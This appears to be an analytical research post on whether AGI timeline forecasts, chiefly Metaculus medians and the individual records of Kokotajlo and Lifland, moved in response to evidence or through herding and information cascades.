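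To apply the test to a series of AGI dates, someone would need the full probability distribution behind each date. A change from 1% to 99% is large on any question because probabilities only run from 0 to 100%, but the size of a change in dates depends on how uncertain the forecaster was. A change from 2035 to 2045 is large for a forecaster who was nearly sure of 2035 and small for one whose distribution covers the whole century. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values, however volatile, could come from a consistent forecaster if the possible outcomes are spread widely enough.

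### How a hundred people can carry the evidence of two

Neither test explains how a mistaken view could spread among careful people. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how this could happen even if everyone reasons correctly. Its model covers people deciding whether to adopt something, such as a new crop, but it works as well for a question such as "Will AGI arrive before 2035?"

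Suppose a group is asked a question whose answer is, at first, equally likely to be yes or no. Each person has a private piece of evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time. They answer one after another, and each hears the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them.

1. The first person has only her own evidence, so her answer reveals it.
2. If the second person's evidence agrees with her answer, he repeats it. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he is at 50%. Assume he then goes with his own evidence. His answer reveals his evidence too.
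3. If the first two both said yes, the third person says yes whatever her evidence is, because at worst it is two against one. Her answer therefore reveals nothing.
4. The fourth person knows this, so he has the same information to go on as the third, and he also says yes. So does everyone after him.

If the first two people disagree, their evidence cancels out and the third is in the same position as the first. A cascade begins as soon as a pair agrees. The chance that both members of a pair are wrong is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the chance that both are right is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The chance that the cascade settles on the wrong answer is therefore 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%.

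A hundred people who simply followed the first two would add nothing to those two people's evidence. If a hundred people instead pooled their evidence and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than once in ten thousand times.

The followers are reasoning sensibly. The third person, who has heard two people say yes but whose own evidence points to no, should be 70% confident in yes. But an observer who hears a hundred people agree would be wrong to assume that each of them had checked the evidence.

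The 16% depends on how people break ties. In the original model, someone whose evidence is evenly balanced flips a coin. The second person then sometimes agrees with the first by chance, which makes their agreement less informative, and the wrong cascade forms about 25% of the time. Speaking order also matters. If the first speaker's evidence is even slightly better than everyone else's, the second person should defer to her when they disagree, and the whole crowd ends up relying on one person's evidence. According to *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), the Talmud describes how judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, avoided this problem by voting in reverse order of seniority. In AI forecasting, by contrast, the best-known people often publish first and everyone else responds.

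Cascades are also fragile. Suppose two people say yes and others imitate them. However many imitators there are, one new piece of public evidence for no, as strong as any one person's private evidence, is enough to make the next person's own evidence matter again. The same evidence would barely move a consensus based on a hundred separate checks. Bikhchandani and colleagues give a possible example of a cascade from a New Mexico village, where the share of farmers growing a new hybrid corn rose from nothing in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two years later. But the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse, which everyone who ate it could find out, so the reversal may have happened without a cascade.

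The model applies only when people give coarse answers, such as yes or no, which limits its use for timelines. If the third person states a probability, she says 70% when her evidence points to no and 93% when it points to yes, so the next person can tell which way her evidence pointed and use it. Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude in their 2021 review that cascades don't form when people's actions respond to even small differences in their evidence. Metaculus, where people enter a full distribution, should therefore be less prone to cascades than a conversation in which people say only that they have "short timelines". But this protection works only if listeners know what went into each number, and a friend who says "2032" may have spent months on the question or read one report last week.

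### One report heard three times

The followers in a cascade are deferring sensibly. Deference probably turns into herding most often when people count the same evidence more than once.

Suppose a researcher publishes a report that should double a reader's odds that AGI will arrive by 2035. A forecaster who starts at even odds, 1:1, should move to 2:1, or 67%, after reading it. If she instead hears from three friends that AGI is coming soon, and thinks each reached that conclusion independently when all three got it from the report, she doubles her odds three times, to 8:1, or 89%.

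Deferring to her friends was reasonable, because they knew about a report that she hadn't read. The first doubling of her odds was deference, but the other two were herding, because they counted the same report again. If the friends had each done separate work of the same quality, 8:1 would have been correct. If they had read the same report but each had checked a different part of it, the correct odds would have been between 2:1 and 8:1. An observer who sees only that she moved from 50% to 89% can't tell these cases apart without knowing where the friends got their views.

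Forecasters can make similar errors even if none of them copies another. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three language models from different companies, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, possibly because the companies trained them on much of the same text. With a correlation that high, the average of three equally accurate forecasts is about as good as the average of 1.2 independent ones. Three AI safety researchers who have read the same papers and worked in the same offices could also make correlated errors, though nobody has measured the correlation.

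### Why watching the group isn't enough

Double counting is easy to find when the links between people are known, but usually an observer sees only a group whose forecasts moved together. The economist Charles Manski called the resulting difficulty the reflection problem and set it out formally in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993). An observer who wants to know whether a group's average behaviour influences its members can't tell from the behaviour alone without already knowing who belongs to whose group, and may not be able to tell even then.

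The name comes from a comparison with a mirror. Someone who knew nothing about optics could watch a person and their reflection move together all day without learning whether the reflection moves the person, the person moves the reflection, or something else moves both. Manski (2006) points out in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* that watching more people in front of more mirrors wouldn't help.

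Manski (2000), in *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions*, distinguishes three reasons why people in the same group behave alike. Applied to AGI forecasts, they are:

- **Mutual influence.** A forecaster shortens her timeline because her friends have shortened theirs.
- **The group's other characteristics.** Her friends work at AI companies and show her the latest tools, which changes her mind whatever their own forecasts are.
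- **Shared circumstances.** She and her friends all read about GPT-4 on the same day, and each would have moved without the others.

All three would make forecasts move together. A delay between one person's update and the next doesn't identify the cause either, because some people take longer to absorb the same news.

Clarke's 2022 survey of whom people defer to gives a rough idea of who belongs to whose group. If people who named Cotra had shortened their timelines in the months after she did, while people who named Yudkowsky had not, that would suggest influence. But Clarke surveyed people only once, and people who follow Cotra may also read the same papers she does.

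One way to tell herding from evidence is to find an event that changes what people hear from each other without giving them new information about what AI can do. Metaculus creates such an event when it shows forecasters the crowd's figure for the first time. If forecasts bunch around that figure over the next few days, and no AI news has come out, the figure probably caused the shift. An open letter or a popular essay is a less clean test, because it may contain a new argument, and the signatures of well-informed people are also a kind of evidence. An old essay that suddenly gains many new readers would be a better test than either.

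Another way to distinguish herding from a response to evidence is to use news that reaches only some people. Manski gives the example of a school that tutors some of its pupils. If the other pupils' marks rise too, the tutored pupils have probably influenced them. Similarly, only a few outside testers had used GPT-4 in the months before its release. If the testers' friends shortened their timelines during those months, and comparable people who knew no testers did not, the friends were probably responding to the testers.

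That alone wouldn't make it herding, since the testers did know something. The size of the move would help show whether it was. If a tester moved from 20% to 33%, doubling her odds, friends who started at 20% should normally have ended up at 33% or below, because they had only her report of what she had seen. If they moved to 67%, multiplying their odds by eight, they had probably counted her evidence several times, unless they had other evidence of their own.

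Spiro tried a third approach, also on Metaculus, to test whether language models had influenced human forecasters. The study checked whether the crowd's forecasts on 179 questions, all open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, had moved towards the forecasts that language models later gave. They had, with a correlation of 0.20. But they had also moved towards the correct answers, as forecasts do when evidence comes in, and after adjusting for this, the remaining movement towards the models' forecasts was too small to distinguish from zero. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it can't rule out some influence. Nobody can apply the same adjustment to AGI forecasts yet, because it requires knowing the correct answer.

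### Patterns to look for

For AGI, the best available approach is to compare several imperfect signs. Five explanations are worth separating: public evidence, private evidence, herding, composition effects, and foresight, meaning predicting later progress from older public results.

Herding should make forecasts bunch together, but so should a clear result that everyone interprets the same way. Forecasters may also have reasons to stand out. Mitchell and Pearce (2004), in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, studied the *Wall Street Journal*'s panel of economists because earlier work had suggested that professionals make more extreme forecasts than they would if they cared only about accuracy. A community's forecasts could therefore be widely spread despite a lot of imitation, if a few people gain attention by naming very early or very late dates.

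It seems more promising to compare the size of a shift with how surprising the preceding results were. Benchmark forecasts recorded in advance, such as those in Steinhardt's contest, give a rough measure of that surprise. It would favour evidence if timelines moved most after the biggest surprises, and herding if they moved most after the most talked-about releases, whether or not those releases beat expectations.

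But people who follow evidence honestly don't react in proportion to it. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. A community without any herding might therefore shorten its timelines too much after a minor demonstration and too little after a major advance. Only a very poor match between how surprising the evidence was and how far timelines moved would be strong evidence of herding.

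A reversal can also be ambiguous. If people lengthen their timelines after a disappointing model, they may be following the evidence, or the disappointment may have broken a cascade in which people adopted short timelines because others had. The reversal would point clearly to herding only if it were much larger than the news justified, or if it followed a well-known person's change of mind without any news.

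The table gives the pattern that each explanation would most naturally produce. The last column marks the observations that fit several of them.

| What to look at | Public evidence | Private evidence | Foresight | Herding | Composition | Fits several explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of movement | Most people move soon after a release | People with inside access move first | A few people without inside access move before the release | Well-known people move first, then those who listen to them | The group's median moves but individuals don't | Early movers: private evidence or foresight. A late wave: herding or slow reactions to public evidence |
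| Spread of forecasts | Narrows if people agree about what the result means | Insiders and outsiders move apart, then closer after the release | Early movers stand apart until others catch up | Narrows around a prominent forecast, even without news | Narrows if people with unusual views leave | Narrowing: any of the five |
| Size against surprise | Larger after results that beat written forecasts | Small for insiders at the release, because they have already moved | Small at the release, because the result was expected | Depends on how many others moved and how much attention the release got | Depends on how many people joined or left | A small move at the release: private evidence or foresight |
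| Later reversal | Follows disappointing results | Follows if the released system, or later inside results, disappoint | Follows if the trend breaks | Sudden, after minor news or a prominent person's change of mind | Follows when the newcomers leave | Reversal after a disappointing release: public evidence, private evidence, foresight or herding |
| New entrants | Reach similar dates from the same results, even without seeing the group's figure | Start later than insiders until the release | Start later than the early movers | Start near the group's figure if they have seen it, and elsewhere if they haven't | Start earlier than existing members, who stay put | Entrants who agree with a figure they have seen: public evidence or herding |
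| Response to essays | Small unless the essay contains new results or arguments | Large if the author has inside access | Small among early movers, who already accept the argument | Large when the author is prominent, even if the material is old | The essay attracts new members but doesn't move existing ones | A large response to a prominent insider: private evidence or herding |

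## Metaculus medians before and after major releases

The two Metaculus questions provide the longest series in which to look for these patterns. Both have been open since 2020, so they have medians from before and after almost every major release from GPT-3 onwards. Forum posts often confuse the two questions, even though their medians have differed by three to 15 years.

Most of the older figures come from people who recorded them at the time. Scott Alexander's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) and *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), both in Astral Codex Ten, give the weak question's median 14 months apart. Leong's *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) drew attention to a fall that April, and commenters added figures from the previous two years. Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023) gives both medians just after GPT-4's release. New Savanna's *The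 end of the world is getting nearer* (2022) contains a log of the weak question, which the blog treated as a countdown to the end of the world. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* and Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* each give a pair of medians for the same date. The figures for the start of 2025 and January 2026 come from 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, and the other recent figures come from copies of Metaculus's own pages.

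| Date of the figure | Weak question | Strong question | Major release shortly before | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Not yet open | | The Decoder |
| August 2020 | 2032 | | GPT-3 | Leong |
| November 2020 | 2032 | | | Leong |
| 8 February 2021 | 2036 | | | Astral Codex Ten |
| October 2021 | 2047 | | | Leong |
| About early April 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 | Chinchilla | The Decoder |
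| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | | PaLM, DALL-E 2 | Leong |
| 18 April 2022 | 2033 | | | Astral Codex Ten |
| 21 April 2022 | January 2032 | | | New Savanna |
| 19 June 2022 | January 2029 | | Gato | New Savanna |
| July 2022 | March 2029 | June 2036 | | New Savanna; artifex |
| September 2022 | | July 2043 | | artifex |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | | Hadshar |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 | | ChatGPT | New Savanna |
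| 24 March 2023 | About mid-2025 | About 2033 | GPT-4 | Leong |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | GPT-4 | The Decoder |
| Undated, probably late 2024 | October 2027 | July 2032 | | Metaculus |
| Start of 2025 | | July 2031 | o1, o3 (announced) | 80,000 Hours |
| By February 2025 | | April 2030 | o3 (announced) | Metaculus |
| 2025, by September | April 2027 | | | Metaculus |
| Mid-October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 | GPT-5 | Metaculus |
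| End of October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | | Metaculus |
| January 2026 | | November 2033 | | 80,000 Hours |
| Spring 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | | Metaculus |
| Mid-2026 or later | September 2027 | November 2030 | Claude Mythos Preview | Metaculus |

The commenter Artifex bet that the strong question's median would swing both ways. People tend to record the median when it has just moved, so the record has many entries around the falls and few in between, with almost none from the summer of 2023 to late 2024.

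### GPT-3 and the drift of 2021

The median on the weak question began at about 2050, with some 20 forecasters. OpenAI published GPT-3 at the end of May 2020, and by August the median was 2032. The median probably fell after the release, but there is no figure from just before it, and a few new forecasters could have caused the whole drop in a group that small.

OpenAI's staff had shorter timelines than Metaculus forecasters before GPT-3 was public. New Savanna quotes a February 2020 report by the journalist Karen Hao that OpenAI employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive, and that half expected it within 15 years. That would be by 2035, while the Metaculus median at the time was still around 2050. The vote was mostly for fun, Hao mentions no fixed definition of AGI, and people who think AGI is close are more likely to work at OpenAI. Still, if staff had seen evidence that wasn't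 yet public, we would expect their timelines to shorten first.

The median then rose from 2032 in November 2020 to 2036 in February 2021 and 2047 in October 2021, an increase of 15 years in 11 months. The passing of time without AGI explains at most about one of those years. A commenter on Leong's 2022 post wondered whether forecasters were disappointed that OpenAI hadn't announced GPT-4. The writer Gwern Branwen, who had long argued that language models would keep improving with scale, remembered 2021 as full of research that supported this view. No bad result explains the rise, which was as large as any of the later falls.

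The drift looks bigger than it was because, given the shape of the crowd's distribution, a fairly small change in belief can move the median by a decade, particularly to a later date. In February 2021, according to Astral Codex Ten, the middle half of the distribution ran from 2029 to 2059, with about a 10% chance of AGI within a few years and another 10% chance that it would take more than a century. The 25 percentage points between the median and the upper quartile covered the 23 years from 2036 to 2059. If they were spread evenly, the crowd gave about a 62% chance of AGI by 2047, and shifting 12 points from before 2047 to after it would have been enough to move the median to that year. Moving the median seven years earlier, to 2029, would have taken 25 points.

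### April 2022

The best-documented fall in the Metaculus median took about two weeks and followed Chinchilla, PaLM and DALL-E 2, which came out between 29 March and 6 April 2022. In early April Yudkowsky also posted "MIRI Announces New 'Death With Dignity' Strategy" on LessWrong. He wrote that he had become extremely pessimistic after a career spent trying to prevent dangerous AI, which he expected to arrive fairly soon and probably kill everyone.

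By 10 April another LessWrong writer had concluded from that week's papers that there was a better than 30% chance of AI reaching extremely dangerous levels within three to seven years. The writer called on the effective altruism community to pull the "fire alarm" and switch to mass public advocacy. Several readers objected. One said that crying wolf does harm even if the systems turn out to be important, and another put the chance of AGI within ten years below 10%. The writer soon struck out the call for an alarm, apologised for a rash post, and said it had partly expressed exasperation at the news, but kept the estimate of how soon roughly human-level AI might come. The retraction is therefore weak evidence that the forecast itself was panic.

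A reader of the post said that Metaculus forecasts had barely moved in response to the papers. Someone else replied that the median on the weak AGI question had moved from 2043 to 2039 within a week, on fewer than 18 new forecasts. The question then had 298 forecasters. By 12 April it had 354, and the median was 2036. Leong called this a massive update and attributed it to the recent papers.

The median kept falling after Alexander wrote about it on 18 April, when it was 2033. On the afternoon of the 19th it fell from November 2032 at about two o'clock to June 2032 by a quarter to five, which New Savanna's author noted with some alarm. Two days later it was January 2032. No major release came out between the 6th and the 21st, so the later part of the fall was either a slow reaction to the papers or a reaction to other people.

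Alexander thought it was odd that Metaculus forecasters had cut the expected wait from about 20 years to about ten. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the papers didn't seem to him more important than GPT-3 or the original DALL-E, and that he could think of four or five equally exciting results from the previous decade. He also pointed out that the median had already been at 2033 in 2020. It moved away from that date during 2021, then returned to it in two weeks.

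Alexander suggested another explanation, an information cascade possibly set off by Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity." The post contained nothing about timelines that Yudkowsky hadn't said before, but its emotional framing affected people much more. Many of the people who forecast AI on Metaculus read LessWrong, and an earlier debate there between Yudkowsky and Christiano had moved a related Metaculus question by a few percentage points. Alexander, who admitted to being "kind of panicky" himself, worried about a cascade because the community was insular and Yudkowsky was convincing. He knew that many people who had been moderately worried a few months earlier were now very worried, but he didn't know whether that would move Metaculus forecasts.

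The essay came out in the same fortnight as three major results, so its effect can't be separated from theirs. It would have been a good test of herding in a month without major results, because it was prominent and its material on timelines was old.

Basil Halperin, commenting on Leong's post, worked out that the number of forecasters had grown by a quarter in a month, from 284 to 354. He asked whether the old forecasters had changed their minds or new ones with shorter timelines had joined. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so the newest 24 carried half of the total weight and the newest 70 carried about seven eighths. If the 70 newcomers' forecasts were the most recent, they could have moved the median from the 2040s to 2036 without any earlier forecaster revising. Some earlier forecasters surely did revise, though, which would have put their forecasts among the newest too.

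Another commenter thought the newcomers had come because of the papers, the panic on LessWrong and the attention Alexander's readers gave the question. The commenter couldn't tell whether the newcomers had thought carefully about the new results or simply followed the crowd, because no money was at stake, the subject was charged and people were socially rewarded for sharing the group's view.

The fall began mainly because of the news. The median dropped from 2043 to 2039 before most of the newcomers arrived, and PaLM in particular was relevant to the question, which includes tests of language and mathematics. The cause of the rest of the fall is harder to determine. If it had been only panic, the median should have recovered once people calmed down, but the weak question's median never did, and by June it had fallen another three years. A drop caused by a change in membership wouldn't have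 reversed unless the newcomers left or the earlier forecasters came back to revise their forecasts, so the lack of a recovery is stronger evidence against panic than against a change in membership.

### Gato and the forecast of a forecast

DeepMind announced Gato on 12 May. The weak median went from January 2032 in late April to January 2029 on 19 June, and Yudkowsky's remark about the "empty string" shows that some of the movement came within days of the announcement. Of the releases, Gato had the clearest effect. That effect was also the best justified, because the question requires a single system that can both handle language and play a video game.

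Gato is also the only case with forecasts from before and after by a named forecaster, David Johnston, who moved from 2034 to 2026. He said he deferred somewhat to the crowd, but the crowd's forecast just before Gato was about 2032, so deference would have pulled him towards a later date than the one he chose. He is one of several hundred forecasters, and he explained himself because he was defending the crowd in an argument, so his reasons may not be typical.

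Metaculus had already been trying to forecast its own forecasts for almost two years when Yudkowsky suggested the idea in April. Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first…* (2020) opened in July 2020, before the strong question existed, and asked what AGI date the site's top forecasters would give two years later. The median answer from 81 people was May 2035, and the middle half of answers ranged from May 2031 to October 2040. The top forecasters' date turned out to be June 2030.

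The crowd had given less than a 25% chance to an answer that early. This is only weak support for the charge that the crowd moves in a predictable direction, because things with a probability just under 25% happen fairly often, and this was one question. Forecasting also closed on 26 April 2022, 16 days before Gato, so forecasters could not react to it. More strangely, the weak question itself was already at early 2032 that week, three years earlier than the crowd's prediction of where the top forecasters would be in July. Some of the 81 forecasters may have expected the April fall to reverse. Others had probably answered in 2020 or 2021 and never updated their forecasts.

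On 3 July the public median was March 2029, 15 months earlier than the top forecasters' median. If skilled forecasters change their forecasts less during periods of excitement, then excitement explains part of the shift in the public median. But the 15-month gap is small compared with the full shift, which was more than 13 years since the start of April.

That same week, on 30 June, Google published Minerva, whose MATH score was far above what Steinhardt's forecasters had expected. It was the biggest recorded surprise of the summer, in a subject that the question tests, yet the weak median moved slightly later, from 5 March 2029 on 22 June to 21 March 2029 on 3 July. Three days is a short time to react, and many forecasters may already have assumed that school-level mathematics was within reach. Still, this little-publicised surprise had no visible effect on the median, while three well-publicised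 results in April had moved it by a decade.

### How much of the fall came before ChatGPT

ChatGPT got far more attention than any release in April 2022, but the median on the weak question barely moved. On 31 October 2022 the median was 2028, and on 9 December, nine days after the release, it was 30 October 2027. New Savanna looked for an effect and concluded that if there was one, it was small. This counts against the idea that publicity alone moves Metaculus medians. The forecasters followed AI closely, and most of what ChatGPT could do was familiar to anyone who had used OpenAI's earlier models.

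The weak median fell by about 19 years between its peak of 2047 in October 2021 and the release of ChatGPT, then by two or three more by the spring of 2023. Nearly nine tenths of the fall therefore came before the release. Most of the fall also came before the release when measured from the 2020 low of 2032, with a drop of four years before ChatGPT and two or three after it.

The first drop stands out less when measured by the time left. In October 2021 the median forecast put AGI about 25 years away. A year later it was about five and a half years away, and by late March 2023 a little over two. Someone planning a career around AGI would have found the second drop nearly as important as the first, since it more than halved the time remaining.

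The strong question's median moved somewhat differently. It was in mid-2057 around the start of April 2022, 2040 at the end of October, and between 2031 and 2033 in the spring of 2023. About two thirds of the fall came before ChatGPT, but the remaining seven to nine years were still more than the weak question moved. A figure of 2038 appears in *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*, where a reader was puzzled that the strong date came 11 years after the weak one. The figure is undated, but the gap puts the weak question at 2027, which fits the winter of 2022 to 2023. If the figure is from that winter, most of the strong question's fall after October came when ChatGPT had been out for at least a few weeks. Some of that fall was probably due to GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March, but without figures from January or February, nobody can tell how much came earlier.

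A commenter on Leong's 2023 post defended people who shortened their timelines only after these releases. The commenter wrote that news about AGI had sounded to most people just like cryptocurrency hype, and that they could tell GPT-4, which worked, from IBM's Watson, which hadn't, only by using a system. This explains a late change among the general public better than one among Metaculus forecasters, who had mostly shortened their timelines already.

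### The turn in December 2021

Another commenter, Gabe M, plotted the strong question's median against time. A straight line through the points fell by 5.5 years for every year that passed, and on that trend the median would reach the current date on 9 October 2025. With only the data from 2022 onwards, the line fell by 16 years per year and the date was 31 October 2023. AGI had not arrived by either date, and in October 2025 the strong median was still eight years away. Downloading the data a second time had already changed the first slope from 6.5 to 5.5, which suggests the trend was a weak basis for extrapolation.

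Branwen saw an upside-down V in the same plot. The median drifted later through 2021, then turned in about December and "drop[ped] like a stone". He couldn't explain the date, because he remembered nothing pivotal in December. A turn in February 2022 or later would have made sense to him, given Chinchilla, PaLM, Gato and the rest.

If the turn was real, it is the most interesting point in the series, because a fall that starts before the public results suggests foresight, private evidence or social influence. A commenter called dsj offered chain-of-thought prompting as public evidence that could explain it. This technique, in which a model does better on hard problems by writing out its steps, was starting to attract attention at about that time. The cause may also have been social, since in December 2021 Yudkowsky published an attack on Cotra's report, saying that his own behaviour implied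 a median well before 2050, and the strong question's forecasters were the sort of people who would have read it.

But dsj doubted that anyone could date the turn to a particular month. Some forecasts from early 2022 were later than any from the end of 2021, and the data fitted a single steep drop in early 2022 about as well as a decline that began in December, so the choice of trend line could determine the conclusion. This doubt seems right, because the strong median moved from June 2036 to July 2043 between July and September 2022 for no reason that anyone has identified, and a series that volatile can also produce a false turning point. The weak question's median peaked at 2047 in October 2021, which is weak evidence for a turn before the April papers, although it had fallen only to 2042 or 2043 by the start of April.

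### Reasoning models, a lull and a reversal

The weak median moved later again after GPT-4. It was January 2026 in the spring of 2023 and about October 2027 roughly a year and a half later, probably in late 2024. It moved 21 months, about as far as forecasters would have moved it simply because time was passing and no system had qualified.

OpenAI announced o1 and o3 in the last four months of 2024. The strong question's median was July 2032 in the undated figure from about that time. It was July 2031 at the start of 2025 and April 2030 by February. If the undated figure is the earliest, the median appears to have fallen by about two years during and after the two announcements. Forecasting AI Futures' *Forecasting AGI*, from early 2025, also puts the median around mid-2030, with an interquartile range of December 2026 to March 2039.

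The connection between reasoning models and the question's criteria is less obvious. Forecasting AI Futures guessed that o3 would score above 50% on the APPS programming test, where the question required 90%, and thought the robot requirement was probably the hardest part. Reasoning models did not directly improve robots. Forecasters who shortened their dates because of o3 must have expected better reasoning to help with robotics soon, or were answering the question in the title rather than its detailed criteria.

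The median on Anthony's weak question also moved earlier, though it is hard to say when because the two copies that show the change are undated. The question's text stayed the same throughout. The median was 21 October 2027 with 1,523 forecasters and 30 May 2027 with 1,531, a shift of almost five months with only eight more people. Either some existing forecasters also revised their forecasts, or the eight new ones had very short timelines and were weighted heavily.

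During 2025 the strong median moved from July 2031 to November 2033. Up to a year of that shift could come from time passing. 80,000 Hours attributes the rest mainly to disappointment with reasoning models. People had hoped that training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, would also make AI better at messier jobs like booking a flight, but it mostly didn't. More than two thirds of the models' improvement also seemed to come from giving them longer to think, which developers could not keep increasing at the same rate without far more chips. The host of the 80,000 Hours podcast said he was not confident in this explanation, because AI companies had always found something else to scale up.

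Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, had been rising about twice as fast since April 2024 as before, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, was in line with that faster trend. The crowd's forecast lengthened while the scores kept improving, so forecasters were reacting to a new interpretation of the results, or to each other. The weak question's median was April 2027 at some point before the end of September and August 2027 in mid-October. The first figure could be from before or after GPT-5's release, so it isn't possible to tell whether the release had its own effect.

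The Metaculus crowd then reversed direction, but later than many of the people it might have been following. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026*, posted in April 2026, found that everyone in its sample of named forecasters who had revised since January now expected AGI sooner. By that spring, the strong median had moved only nine months earlier, from November 2033 to February 2033. The weak median had moved later, from October 2027 to June 2028, by about as much time as had passed. Both medians have moved clearly earlier only in the most recent figures, the weak one to 3 September 2027 and the strong one to 8 November 2030.

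This delay could mean that the crowd waits for prominent people to move, or that it is slower to absorb the same evidence. In a February 2026 update, 80,000 Hours suggested that some of the new excitement was self-reinforcing hype and that the mood was probably changing more than the technology. Progress since then, such as the jump in FrontierMath scores that Todd recorded, has made that harder to believe. The strong median probably moved after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, but its latest figure has no exact date, so the change can't be tied to that release.

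The late end of the distribution moved more than the middle. In late October 2025, the crowd gave a 25% chance that the strong question would resolve after June 2045. In the latest figures, that date is October 2036, while the median moved by less than three years. Either people with very long timelines have shortened them a great deal, or their forecasts now count for less because they are old.

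### What a median can show on its own

That last uncertainty affects the whole series. The number of forecasters on the weak question rose from 354 in April 2022 to 747 by the spring of 2023, so more than half of the later group joined after the median fell that April. Any of the first 354 who hadn't updated their forecasts since then had almost no weight. A median of January 2026 therefore mostly reflects the most recent forecasts, and comparing it with 2042 a year earlier doesn't show how many people changed their minds. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* followed named individuals for this reason.

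Different groups of people also answer different Metaculus questions, and their forecasts can contradict each other. In March 2023 a commenter on Leong's post pointed out that Metaculus forecasters expected superintelligence 42.6 months after weak AGI, but strong AGI about eight years after weak AGI, even though a superintelligence should be able to meet the criteria for strong AGI. Medians of skewed distributions don't have to add up exactly, but few people would knowingly give both answers. In the latest figures, only 357 people have answered the superintelligence question, against about 1,900 for the strong AGI question. The forecast gap between weak AGI and superintelligence is now 28.1 months, which would put superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median for strong AGI, so the contradiction has mostly gone.

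Outside Metaculus, the choice of forecasters made an even bigger difference. When the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ended on 31 October 2022, Metaculus's strong median was 2040. Hadshar reports that the tournament's superforecasters gave a median of 2060, and its experts 2046, for a system that had to meet most of the same criteria but didn't need to control a robot. The 20-year gap between the superforecasters and Metaculus is larger than the weak median's move in any single episode, even though both groups had the same evidence, including PaLM and Gato. Some of the superforecasters argued that Metaculus was biased towards optimism about AI. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours likewise suspects that Metaculus's forecasters are unusually interested in AI.

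Small movements in the medians mean very little, and looking at only one median can suggest a trend that the other contradicts. In the second half of October 2025, the weak median moved two months later and the strong median moved four months earlier, with no major release to explain either change.

The larger movements show that ChatGPT did not cause most of the fall in the weak question's median. They also show that the crowd did not move steadily in one direction, since its forecasts moved later for most of 2021 and 2025. Gato almost certainly moved the weak median, and the papers of April 2022 probably started the fall that month. The medians can't show how much of that fall came from people who had read the papers, people who had read Yudkowsky, and people who had never forecast on the question before. Comparing the individual forecasts of people who had forecast before 29 March with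 those of people who joined in the following three weeks could show this.

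## Individual forecasts from 2018 to August 2026

A change in one person's forecast can't be caused by people joining or leaving a group. The two best-documented individual records are those of Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who work together at the AI Futures Project, the organization behind *AI 2027*. In January 2026, after newspapers misreported a change in their views, the project published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which lists both forecasters' medians for AGI and the reasons they had written down or could remember. The project defines AGI as an AI that can match or beat the best human experts in almost every kind of mental work, though the older forecasts fit this definition only loosely.

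### Kokotajlo, 2018 to January 2026

| Date of forecast | Median | Stated reason | Nearest major release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | None recorded | None |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | None recorded | GPT-3 (not yet out) |
| November 2020 | 2030, for a "point of no return" | None recorded | GPT-3 |
| August 2021 | 2029 | None recorded | GPT-3 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | None recorded | ChatGPT |
| February 2025 | 2028 | An argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic; a slowdown in pretraining | o3 (announced) |
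| August 2025 | End of 2029 | A conversation with Ryan Greenblatt | GPT-5 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | Slower progress than in *AI 2027* | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | A new forecasting model | Claude Opus 4.5 |

Kokotajlo never stated the first two medians. In 2018 he gave a 30% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, and in early 2020 he raised it to 40%. The AI Futures Project guessed that these probabilities meant medians of "something like" 2070 and 2050. Assuming a constant yearly chance of AGI instead gives medians of about 2061 and 2047. Kokotajlo's ten-point increase therefore moved the median 20 or 14 years earlier, depending on how the probability is assumed to be spread over time.

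The November 2020 figure is for the point of no return rather than AGI. A month earlier, *The date of AI Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) had defined this as the time when it becomes too late to reduce the risk from AI. It could come well before AGI, for example if AI-powered persuasion left people too divided to take the problem seriously. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was probably later than 2030, so the 20-year fall during 2020 overstates how much his AGI timeline shortened. GPT-3's release in the middle of that year is the obvious explanation for the rest of the fall, but the record doesn't include his reasons.

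### What moved him to 2027?

Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2029 in early 2022 and 2027 by December, just after ChatGPT came out. He was working at OpenAI by then, so he can't have learned much from the launch about what the model could do. He had also expected rapid progress. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says his August 2021 scenario for the years to 2026 matched events closely enough that a reader who missed the date might mistake it for a slightly garbled history.

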